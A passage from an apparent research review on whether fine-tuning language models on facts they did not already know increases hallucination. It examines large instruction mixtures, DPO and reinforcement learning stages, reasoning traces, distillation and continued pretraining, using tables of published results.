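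The shuffled and ordered sets matched on all four quantities in the invented example, so none of them can explain the difference. The test facts were absent from the final known examples, so the model could not have relearned them there and must have retained many of the facts it had seemed to lose. In this experiment, at least, much of the forgetting was a failure to produce stored facts. Gekhman and colleagues could not distinguish this failure from the loss of the facts themselves.

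This is another reason to expect some dilution in large mixtures. Near the end of training, half of the examples in the invented small set contain an unknown fact, compared with about one in 90 in the large set. If the other examples worked like a patch, the large mixture would repair much of the damage as training went on. But KnownPatch used known facts about named people, while most of the extra examples in the large set are requests for code, summaries or translations. Dang and colleagues did not test whether such examples restore attention to names.

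Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, also brought known facts back late in training. They first trained Qwen2 7B on MaybeKnown facts, after which about a fifth of the facts it had known best dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes were random variation between rounds of probing. In a second stage, they trained on the facts that were now MaybeKnown and mixed in a sample of HighlyKnown ones. They report that this helped the model learn more facts while preserving those it had mastered. Their results support mixing in known facts, but they did not vary the share of unknown facts, so the results do not show how much a larger mixture would help.

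### Larger mixtures in practice

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on Tülu 3, a public instruction mixture much larger than the 3,468 Open Assistant examples used in their main comparison. They also compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one that its developers had fine-tuned on their own instruction data, Dolci, and one that Becker and colleagues trained on Open Assistant. The claim counts below are calculated from the published figures.

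| Base model | Instruction data | Supported-claim rate, WildHalu | Supported-claim rate, Biography | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Open Assistant | 76.6% | 36.0% | 28 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Tülu 3 | 79.1% | 34.4% | 16 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Open Assistant | 77.9% | 37.3% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolci | 77.9% | 30.7% | 31 |

Tülu 3 gave a rate 2.5 points higher on WildHalu and 1.6 points lower on Biography. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger dataset alone does not remove the problem. For comparison, UNITcut raised the Biography rate to 45.1% with only the Open Assistant examples.

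The Tülu 3 result looks worse after accounting for answer length. The Tülu 3 model's biographies contained little more than half as many claims as the Open Assistant model's, which should have raised its accuracy rate, but the rate was slightly lower. Its WildHalu answers were also shorter, at about 16 claims instead of 21, which could account for the small gain there. Refusals had almost no effect, since each model declined no more than four prompts on either test.

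Training on Tülu 3, the larger mixture, improved the model's scores on other tests without making its biographies more reliable. The model scored 71.7 for following instructions, compared with 57.5 after training on Open Assistant, and it also scored higher on programming.

The OLMo comparison points in the same direction, but less clearly than the pooled rates suggest. Averaging the share of true claims per answered biography, instead of pooling all claims, gives about 33.5% for Dolci and 34.8% for Open Assistant. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from long, inaccurate biographies.

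Neither comparison tests dilution directly. The mixtures contain different requests and responses, and may differ in how often they include refusals and how confidently they state facts. Becker and colleagues do not measure how many claims in Tülu 3 or Dolci were unknown to the base models. A larger mixture could have a lower share of unknown claims but many more of them in total. The training settings they publish are for Open Assistant, so it is uncertain how many times the model trained on each Tülu 3 example. The OLMo developers' training procedure may also have differed in other ways.

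These results are good evidence that more varied instruction data alone does not make a model accurate about obscure people. They do not show that unknown facts caused the errors, because a 4-billion-parameter model knows little about many of the people in Biography and might have made similar mistakes after training on a large mixture with no unknown facts.

### No direct test at full scale

Gekhman, Dang, Wu, Becker and their colleagues varied the unknown content of their training data, but only in sets far smaller than 100,000 examples. In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained only on isolated facts, such as a state's capital or the language of a written work. None of these teams varied the unknown content of a large mixture of different tasks, so their results don't show whether such a mixture dilutes the effect.

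Some developers consider the risk plausible enough to act on. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned the instruction data for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining. *PRISM* (2026) describes NOVA, a method that filters instruction data by how familiar each example is to the model. Measuring the size of the problem would require training the same model on the same large mixture with and without such filtering.

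Labelling a large mixture would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively so. Becker and colleagues paid about $44 for the outside model that labelled and rewrote their 3,468 examples, and they say that large mixtures will need a cheaper method. At the same price per example, 900,000 examples would cost roughly $11,000, plus the computing needed to draw about 100 million short answers from the base model. Labelling a random sample of a few thousand Tülu 3 examples would cost far less, and would be enough to estimate the mixture's share of unknown claims and check whether it is lower than Open Assistant's.

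A direct test could place the same 10,000 unknown facts in mixtures of 20,000, 200,000 and 900,000 examples. For each size, a second model would train on the same mixture, but with the unknown facts replaced by known facts of the same type. If the harm depends on the proportion of unknown facts in the mixture, the gap between the two models should almost vanish at the largest size. If the gap persists, measuring how many of the unknown facts the first model learned would help show whether the harm depends on memorising them.

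## Does the effect survive preference training and reinforcement learning?

Most of the experiments described so far tested models straight after supervised fine-tuning. Developers of released assistants usually follow this with preference optimisation, often DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes answers and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as matching the solution to a mathematics problem. Either stage could weaken the effect of unknown facts by penalising false claims or rewarding refusals, or preserve it by rewarding detailed, confident answers.

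### What the two stages reward

For each pair of responses, DPO minimises this loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to request $x$, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant.

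In preference training, a model learns only from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. It learns caution if the preferred response admits ignorance and the rejected one invents an answer, but it learns to state details it does not know if the preferred response contains more facts than it knows. In the FLAME pilot, the choice of pairs determined whether DPO made biographies more or less accurate.

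In RLVR, the model typically answers each question several times, and training compares the answers with one another. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, gives the advantage of answer $i$ as its reward minus the average reward of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Training makes a response more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that its reward is above the average for responses to the same question. In mathematics, a correct answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two refusals. The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess has an advantage of +7/8, while the wrong answers and refusals each have −1/8, and the model learns to guess. If all eight responses had failed, every advantage would be zero, and the OLMo developers discard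 such groups. Rewarding only correctness therefore does not train a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

Some rewards discourage models from guessing. Kang and colleagues, for example, subtracted points for wrong answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes several later methods that prepare data for the reinforcement learning stage so that models learn to decline to answer when they lack the knowledge.

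### What developers do about unknown facts

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers write that post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining, should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and they cite the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, sampled its answers, and had it judge them. They used the results to train the model to answer questions it had knowledge about and refuse those it was unsure of. They also added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where the pretraining data contained contradictions or errors.

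The OLMo 3 developers say they chose many of their preference pairs to contrast responses from stronger and weaker models. For Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion. Instruct, the version for everyday conversation, used similar contrasts, along with pairs ranked by a judge model and a preference for concise answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs probably lacks some of the facts in a much larger model's responses, so the pairs could reintroduce the mismatch found in supervised data. They could also teach caution, if "I don't know" appears more often in the larger model's responses.

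The reinforcement learning data for OLMo 3 Instruct contains about 172,000 prompts. Roughly 37% are mathematics problems, 29% general conversation, 22% requests with precise formatting or content rules, and 12% programming. The developers say that a judge model scores responses to the conversation prompts, sometimes using a reference answer. Without a reference answer, the judge can penalise a false claim only if it detects the error.

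Developers also use "hallucination" for problems unrelated to missing facts. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes using DPO to reduce "tool hallucination", or errors in how the model uses external tools. NVIDIA did not use DPO in the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved similar results.

### OLMo 3 after each stage

The OLMo developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, and Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version after all three. The table's last row shows their Recall Rewrite model, which had only supervised fine-tuning. The rates and refusals are published figures, and the claim counts are calculated from them.

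| OLMo 3 7B | Biographies declined (of 500) | Supported-claim rate, Biography | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Supported-claim rate, WildHalu | False claims, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 9 | 21 | 77.9% | about 1,970 |
| After DPO | 200 | 45.7% | 17 | 21 | 76.6% | about 2,310 |
| After RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | 18 | 17 | 78.5% | about 1,980 |
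| Recall Rewrite, SFT only | 120 | 47.3% | 10 | 11 | 82.7% | about 1,410 |

The supported-claim rate on Biography rose by 21 points over the two later training stages. Becker and colleagues suggest that such stages can make a model more reliable. Much of the rise came with an increase in refusals, from 9 to 200 after DPO alone. Unknown claims in supervised data seem to make a model answer when it should decline, but later training can evidently change that tendency, whatever caused it in OLMo.

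The model also made more true claims about the people it still described. After DPO it made 5,230 true claims about 300 people, or about 17 per biography, compared with 4,638 about 491 people before. Even if all the earlier true claims had been about those 300 people, they would have averaged only about 15 per biography, so dropping the worst biographies can't explain the whole change.

The number of false claims per biography stayed at about 21, but the people the model still described were probably better known, so DPO may have increased the number of false claims about them. The biographies grew from about 31 claims to 38. Biographies also grew longer when Lin and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to Llama 2.

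Reinforcement learning more clearly improved what the model wrote. The model made about 1,700 fewer false claims in total across its biographies, with only 29 more refusals. Those refusals could not explain the whole drop, because 29 biographies at 38 claims each would contain only about 1,100 claims, even if all of them were false. This assumes that the 29 biographies would have been of average length and that the model otherwise described the same people.

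On WildHalu, where the model rarely declined to answer at any stage, DPO and RLVR together had little net effect. The number of false claims rose after DPO and returned almost exactly to its original level after RLVR, while the number of true claims ended about 4% higher.

Scores on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, give some evidence about recall. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 16.5 after supervised fine-tuning, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 23.7, 28.5 and 25.0 at the same stages. The rise after DPO suggests that the supervised versions still held some facts they failed to state, as Dang and colleagues found when they put known facts at the end of training, although the preference data may also have taught the models a few answers. The fall after reinforcement learning could mean that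 the models lost facts or that they declined more questions, since a refusal earns no credit.

### Later stages compared with better supervised data

Recall Rewrite gave OLMo a higher supported-claim rate on WildHalu than any of the official stages, with about 29% fewer false claims than the finished model. On Biography, the Recall Rewrite model's rate was 4.5 points below the finished model's, but it described 109 more people, some of them presumably obscure. It made about 10 true claims per biography, compared with about 18 for the finished model.

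The same trade-off appears in Qwen 3 4B. Alibaba's Instruct model had a supported-claim rate of 60.5% on Biography and 85.9% on WildHalu, compared with 56.2% and 84.2% for the Recall Rewrite version. The two declined to write almost the same number of biographies, 243 and 252. But in each biography it wrote, the official model made more claims of both kinds, about 24 true and 15 false, compared with 10 true and 8 false for the Recall Rewrite version. The official model also did much better on the four general tests, averaging 80.7 compared with 68.9.

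Becker and colleagues warn that the Qwen comparison is not controlled. Alibaba used different instruction data and far more training stages, and its data may have included some of the test material. No intermediate versions of the Qwen model are available, so nobody can tell at which stage the refusals appeared.

### The missing comparison

The OLMo results show how one model changed, but measuring the effect of unknown facts requires comparing two models. Suppose that after SFT, 35% of claims are supported for a model trained on ordinary data and 45% for an otherwise identical model trained only on known facts. DPO then raises the first model to 50%. The harm has survived in full if the second model rises to 60%, but has disappeared if it also ends at 50%. The published OLMo stages correspond only to the first model, so they are consistent with either outcome.

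The stages also differ in many ways besides how they treat unknown facts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the OLMo 3 recipe for another purpose, lists 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs covering conversation, precise instructions, programming and science, among other subjects. A gain after DPO could come from better style, longer answers, more refusals or more training.

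Becker and colleagues did not test whether the gains from Recall Rewrite remain after later training. They could do so with two OLMo 3 7B models they already have, one trained on the original Open Assistant responses and the other on the rewritten ones. Putting both through the same DPO and RLVR stages and then comparing them on the same people would show whether the 10-point gap between them on Biography closes.

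### Confident errors in another model

Results from a different set of checkpoints suggest the opposite. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the checkpoint from each stage of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the Tülu 3 recipe on 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted high-confidence wrong answers, defined as those whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Using the geometric mean reduces the influence of an answer's length. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

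| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 recipe | Confident and correct (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 0.28 | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3 | 1.16 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3 | 2.79 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6 | 3.83 | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, partly because confidence rose overall. Confident correct answers became nearly four times as common. But the share of confident answers that were wrong more than tripled, so high confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy at every stage.

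Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Training therefore rewards a larger gap between the two responses even when the model has no knowledge to support either. They tested this by training Mistral 7B Instruct on the same preference pairs for up to ten epochs. Confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 in the first epoch but reached 2,409 after eight. Accuracy fell from 47.6% after one epoch to 43.8% after eight. When they capped the gap, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and confident errors fell slightly. Prolonged preference training can therefore reduce factual accuracy by itself, but the OLMo developers report training for only one epoch at this stage.

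The exact figures need caution because Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% between the base and Instruct versions in one set of results, but rises on both PopQA and TriviaQA in another. The experiments show that confident errors increased after SFT. However, they never varied the unknown facts in the supervised data, so they don't show that SFT on unknown facts caused those errors. They also don't show that the same errors persisted from one stage to the next.

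The Tülu 3 and OLMo results can both be right, because a model can become more willing to decline to write a biography and also more confident in its short answers. Huang and colleagues' prompt asked for only the name of the answer, which discourages refusal. But when they instructed Llama 3 8B Instruct to reply "I do not know" if uncertain, this removed only 18 of 324 confident errors, and the model kept just 65% of its confident correct answers.

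## Does the effect reach step-by-step reasoning?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When a question depends on a fact, the model usually recalls the fact in the trace and then reasons from it, so an error can enter during recall or reasoning.

Darreus Hsiao is one of the people Dang and colleagues invented for their experiments. When asked which field his university subject belongs to, the model should write that he studied dentistry, that dentistry belongs to medicine, and that the answer is medicine. If it recalls music instead of dentistry, it will answer "art", although the rest of its reasoning is sound. If it recalls dentistry but places it under science, the error is in the second step.

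A wrong fact can also lead to the right answer. A model that recalls nursing instead of dentistry will still answer "medicine". The chance of a correct answer is therefore

$$P(\text{correct}) = r\,w + (1-r)\,g$$

where $r$ is the chance that the model recalls the right fact, $w$ is the chance that it then works on that fact correctly, and $g$ is the chance that a wrong fact happens to give the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, $g$ is about a half. For a question that asks for an exact year, it is close to zero. The same damage to recall will therefore cost much more accuracy on some tasks than on others.

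### Twelve reasoning tasks about invented people

Dang and colleagues reused the 3,000 invented people and the main model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from their experiments on training mixtures. They again used continued pretraining to teach the model about some of the people, leaving the rest unknown. The names combine English first names with Chinese surnames so that few match real people.

For each of the four attributes (birth year, death year, university subject and university), the researchers wrote one simple question and three reasoning tasks. One task applies an ordinary step to the fact, such as finding the country of a university. Another compares two people. The third applies an unusual rule, such as multiplying the digits of a birth year. Some tasks also need general knowledge, such as which field dentistry belongs to, so the researchers taught the model each of those facts in 50 paraphrases.

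The team then trained the model for three epochs on all twelve reasoning tasks and the four sets of simple questions. In the baseline run, every example was about a known person. In each of twelve other runs, the team switched only one reasoning task to unknown people. If each task had one example per person, about one in 16 training examples in those runs contained an unknown fact.

On the switched task, average accuracy fell from 70% to 39%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven of the twelve tasks. The questions were about the people reserved for testing, whom the model had learned about in continued pretraining.

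| Reasoning task | Trained on known people | Trained on unknown people |
|---|---|---|
| Give the year ten years after a person's death | 67.7 | 9.1 |
| Pick out every other letter of the subject's name | 70.7 | 14.1 |
| Give the first and last letters of each word in the university's name | 65.3 | 15.6 |
| Name the country of the university | 72.4 | 28.8 |
| Name the field of the subject | 77.3 | 60.3 |
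| Say whether two people's subjects are in the same field | 77.6 | 57.3 |
| Say which of two people died first | 91.4 | 84.9 |

The losses vary as the formula predicts. Adding ten to the wrong year almost never gives the right answer, but a model that recalls two wrong death years can still often pick the person who died first. On the yes-or-no question about fields, accuracy dropped to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

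The researchers marked only the final answers, so their figures do not show directly which step failed. Recall is more likely to have failed, because the training traces about unknown people still showed correct arithmetic and classification. The model had plenty of practice at adding ten to a year but could not practise retrieving a death year that it already held.

### The fact survives, but the question no longer retrieves it

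The damage stayed mostly within the switched task. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies in Dang and colleagues' appendix. The last column gives the share of tokens in each test's text that also appear in the switched task's text.

| Test | Average change in accuracy (points) | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The switched task | −31.2 | 1.00 |
| Simple questions about the same attribute | −2.8 | 0.73 |
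| Simple questions about other attributes | −2.0 | 0.70 |
| Real facts from EntityQuestions | −0.7 | 0.72 |
| Other reasoning tasks about the same attribute | +0.1 | 0.62 |
| Other reasoning tasks about other attributes | −0.3 | 0.59 |

The paper describes a decline in all six groups, but the appendix shows almost no average change on the other reasoning tasks. The small losses on simple questions are uneven. Accuracy on simple questions about university subjects was only 29.7% in the baseline run, and it fell to between 15.7% and 21.0% in four of the twelve runs and rose to 35.5% in another. Without these questions, the average loss on simple questions about the same attribute shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.2.

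The run on death years shows how narrow the damage can be. Training on unknown people cut accuracy from 67.7% to 9.1% when the model had to add ten to the year of death. But accuracy barely changed when the model was asked for the year itself (66.5% to 66.9%) or for the sum of its digits (71.0% to 69.2%). The model evidently still held the death years and could use them in other calculations, but had stopped retrieving them for one kind of question.

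This is hard to explain by interference between similar entities alone. If learning about new people had disturbed the stored facts themselves, performance should have dropped on every task that uses those facts. However, the training data still included a full set of examples about known people for every other task, which may have protected performance on those tasks. For the same reason, the results don't show how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a kind of reasoning that is absent from the training data.

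### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention weights. They measured how much weight the model placed on the person's name in the question when writing the first token of the fact it had to recall. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to the name is strongest, and compared each model with the one trained only on known people.

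As with simple questions, models trained on unknown people placed less weight on the name, and accuracy tended to fall most where attention to the name fell most. A plausible explanation is that training rewards attention to a name only when the name helps predict the fact, which requires the model to have already learned about the person or memorised the example. Because attention weights add up to one, less weight on the name means more on the other words. The model then answers from the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone.

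The correlation between attention and error does not establish that one causes the other. Penalising changes to the attention layers' output helped, as described earlier, which supports a causal role for attention, but the detailed results are mixed. On EntityQuestions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the name fell further. In a model trained only on known people, the same penalty lowered attention to names by 9.2% and accuracy by 3.7%. The penalty restrains everything the attention layers do, so its benefit cannot all come from keeping attention on the name. The team also tested it only on simple questions.

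### Shared wording

If the wording of a question triggers the failure, the model should also fail on other questions with similar wording, whatever they mean. Dang and colleagues tested this with variants of each reasoning task, some with the same meaning in different words and others with a different meaning in almost the same words. The table shows the results, with examples from the task about the field of a person's university major.

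| Wording | Meaning | Example | Shared tokens | Drop in performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "What field does Hakam Cheng's major belong to?" | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar | Same | The same question, starting with "Which field" | 0.97 | 18.80 |
| Similar | Different | A question about the first letter of that field | 0.89 | 16.61 |
| Different | Same | A question about the "academic discipline" of the major he "pursued" | 0.62 | 6.65 |
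| Different | Different | Every other letter of the major's name | 0.52 | 5.90 |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. The loss was 16.61% for a question with a different meaning but similar words, and 6.65% for a question with the same meaning in different words. When the wording was about equally close to the original, changing the meaning made a difference of at most about 2 points, part of which could come from the small remaining difference in shared tokens.

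The sizes of these drops are less certain than their order. The appendix accuracies give a drop of 31 points on the switched task, or almost half of the original accuracy, and neither figure matches 25.57%. The last row covers the other reasoning tasks about the same attribute, for which the appendix shows no average loss. The paper does not explain these differences. The comparison of wordings could also be somewhat unfair, because a model is probably less accurate on unfamiliar phrasing from the start and so has less accuracy to lose.

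The variants also require much the same knowledge, since the question about the field and the question about its first letter both depend on the same fact about the same person. The experiment shows that damage follows shared wording among questions about one attribute, but not that accuracy would fall on an unrelated question because it uses the same words.

Dang and colleagues found similar overall patterns in Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B, and after 1, 5 or 20 epochs of training instead of three. The reasoning traces are a bigger limitation than the choice of models. Each is a few sentences long, follows a fixed template and contains one or two facts about invented people. A trace from a current reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens and include several attempted answers and corrections. If the damage depends on wording, the template probably makes it look more severe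 than it would be in free text, where the same fact can be phrased in many ways.

### How a false fact affects a real trace

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied longer reasoning traces in models that can answer with or without reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 32B. Reasoning made all the models better at simple factual questions. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini's traces with "Let me think" repeated to the same length, its accuracy on EntityQuestions still rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

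The rest came largely from recalling related facts. Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The recalled facts helped even when the researchers removed any that gave away the answer and supplied the others as a list.

The same process also introduces errors. The team used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning traces per question. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the traces with no false facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The gap narrowed but did not disappear.

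None of these models was fine-tuned on unknown facts, so the results do not show that such fine-tuning harms reasoning. They do show two opposite ways reasoning could affect the outcome. If fine-tuning damaged recall within a reasoning trace, the errors would tend to carry through to the answer. But reasoning also gives the model more ways to reach a fact, which could make up for some failures to retrieve it directly.

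### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

Developers often build a small reasoning model by fine-tuning it on traces from a larger one, a method called distillation. This could expose the small model to many unknown facts. A short answer about the tenth king of Nepal contains one fact, but a trace that lists the kings up to the tenth contains at least ten, and the small model may not know most of them. Traces about mathematics state far fewer facts about people and places, so the exposure depends on the subject of the questions.

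Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with the models they started from on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a set of questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. Five of the reasoning models had learned to reason only from supervised traces, and three only through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after the reasoning training.

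| Starting model | Reasoning training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distillation | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Distillation | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Distillation | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Distillation | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| MiMo 7B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
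| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Reinforcement learning | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

Average accuracy on the two tests fell in all five distilled models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The smallest model, which probably shared the least knowledge with its teacher, lost the most. This is consistent with unknown facts causing the harm, but small models may also be easier to disrupt in other ways.

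A fall in factual accuracy after distillation is weak evidence that unknown facts caused it, because accuracy also fell by up to 30 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Unknown facts can't explain that loss, since the model writes all the training text itself and the training adds no outside facts about the world. The clearest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, which share a starting model. Reinforcement learning reduced accuracy more than distillation did on both tests.

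Yao and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated the same line of thought until they reached their length limit, or gave a final answer that contradicted their own reasoning. These errors are not false beliefs. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, such repetition appeared in 17.9% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with 5.8% in a model trained with both methods, so it leaves most of the errors unexplained. The researchers also argue that distilled models lose internal signs of their own uncertainty. But nine of the ten accuracies they report for this test are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which makes it doubtful that the test measured anything separate.

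In the same comparison, four models trained on traces and then with reinforcement learning became slightly more accurate, by 2.2 to 4.0 points on TriviaQA. The later stage might repair the damage, but one of the four comparisons was between Qwen 3 32B with reasoning on and off. The training is the same in both cases, so that comparison measures the benefit of reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of the full training sequence as still under debate.

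Newer work has not settled the matter. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that small models answered correctly before distillation but not afterwards. It reports that the models picked up their teachers' overconfidence and made confident false statements, most often on questions of fact. It attributes these errors partly to missing knowledge, which is odd because the models had answered the questions correctly before. In other failures, the small model began to correct itself and never stopped. When the teacher continued from the same partial trace, it kept to the correct answer 89–95% of the time, so the information in the trace was usually good enough.

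*PhantomBench* (2026) measures fabrication by asking models about terms and entities that do not exist. Reasoning models invented answers more often than other models. They were better at declining when asked whether the thing existed, but much worse when asked for its meaning, date or place, which presumes that it exists. Allowing more reasoning did not increase fabrication, so long traces alone are probably not the cause. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show which part of their training matters.

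None of these studies sorted the facts in the teacher's traces by whether the student already knew them. Wee and Baghdadi came closest to testing a mismatch between teacher and student, but they used short trivia answers, and their training sets differed in the number of "I don't know" responses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they only compared finished models and call for experiments that control the training data. Such an experiment could test whether the student knows each fact in a set of traces, as SLiCK does for short answers, then train it on traces that differ only in how many of those facts are unknown. Training on mathematics traces of the same length would show how much of any loss comes from learning the format of long reasoning.

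### Learning from false statements in the model's own traces

When models are trained with reinforcement learning on factual questions rather than mathematics, their reasoning traces contain claims about the world. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn the false claims in these traces. In their example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then answers the question correctly. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training makes the whole trace more likely, including the claim about Arizona.

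They trained six models from the Qwen and OLMo families on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA, and separately on the same number of questions about a collection of stories and articles. GPT-4.1 mini picked out false claims from traces that had ended in correct answers, and turned each claim into a multiple-choice question in which the claim was one of four options. The memorisation score for a false claim $h$ is

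$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h)$$

Here $M_p$ is the model just before it trains on the trace containing $h$, and $M_T$ is the model at the end of training. The function $a$ is 1 if the model chooses $h$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore the average rise in how often the model chooses the false claim.

The average score was 4.8 points for false claims in rewarded traces and 0.2 for false claims in traces about questions that were never used in training. Models learned withdrawn claims almost as strongly as the others. The effect was strongest for hard questions, probably because a correct answer has a larger advantage when few other attempts reach it, and so produces a larger update. When "None of the above" was an option, models chose it 7.2 points less often after training on the false claim, which suggests more fabrication as well as more errors.

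A rise of 5 points is modest, and choosing a claim from a list is much easier than producing it unprompted. But the models also became more likely to write the false claims. The comparison group has a weakness, because its questions never appeared in training, while the others did. Comparing rewarded and unrewarded traces for the same question would better isolate the effect of the reward.

This route to false statements differs from the one in the short-answer experiments, where the model learned true facts that it had lacked and its other answers became less accurate. In this case the model learns falsehoods that it generated itself, which can happen even if every training question and reference answer is correct. Removing unknown facts from the supervised data would not remove this source of error.

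## Do specialist fine-tuning and continued pretraining cause it?

Ordinary instruction data contains unknown facts by accident, but a hospital that trains a model on its treatment guidelines, or a company that trains one on its product manuals, adds them deliberately. Filtering out the unfamiliar facts would defeat the purpose, so they need a way to teach new facts without damaging what the model already knows. They can fine-tune on questions and answers written from the documents, or continue pretraining on the documents themselves.

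### Documents and answers

Suppose a company wants a model to know that its P-40 pump runs at 6 bar. A fine-tuning example would ask for the pressure and give "6 bar" as the response. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the response, whereas continued pretraining calculates it on every token of a text of length $T$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{response}} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{CPT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

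Most tokens in a manual state no new fact, so the pump's pressure makes up a smaller part of the training text. But manuals, service reports and catalogues may all give the pressure in different words, which helps the model store it in a form it can use elsewhere. Dang and colleagues used this effect when they taught their model about invented people by training it on many rewrites of each biography.

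A manual is also not written as a reply to a question, so training on it does not reward the model for answering questions it cannot answer. If learned guessing were the main cause of the harm, continued pretraining should do little harm. Interference could still cause harm, because new facts about similar names would disturb old ones in both formats.

### Old facts disappear before new ones arrive

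*How do language models learn facts?* tests the effect of training on documents under controlled conditions. The paper calls the last stage of its experiment fine-tuning, but in that stage the model is trained to predict every token of biographies, so it is closer to continued pretraining.

The researchers began with a small network of 44 million parameters and 64,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. Each biography stated these six facts in random order, using sentence templates. For each person, they kept a fifth of the templates for testing, so the model had to recall facts in wording it had not seen with that name.

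During training, they also tested for fabrication on 16,000 people the model had never read about. The benchmark was the entropy of the answers, which is the loss of a model that knows only how common each answer $v$ is:

$$L_0 = -\sum_{v} p(v)\ln p(v)$$

With 50 equally common universities, for example, $L_0$ is ln 50, or about 3.9. A model that arbitrarily puts 90% of its probability on one university and spreads the rest evenly across the other 49 has an average loss of about 6.1.

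The model's loss on the unseen people rose above $L_0$ as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals. Fabrication in this sense therefore appeared during pretraining, before the model had seen any questions. The model was less confident about unseen people than about those it knew, so its confidence partly indicated which answers it had invented. Specialist training therefore starts from a model that already tends to invent facts, but this result does not show that such training makes the tendency worse.

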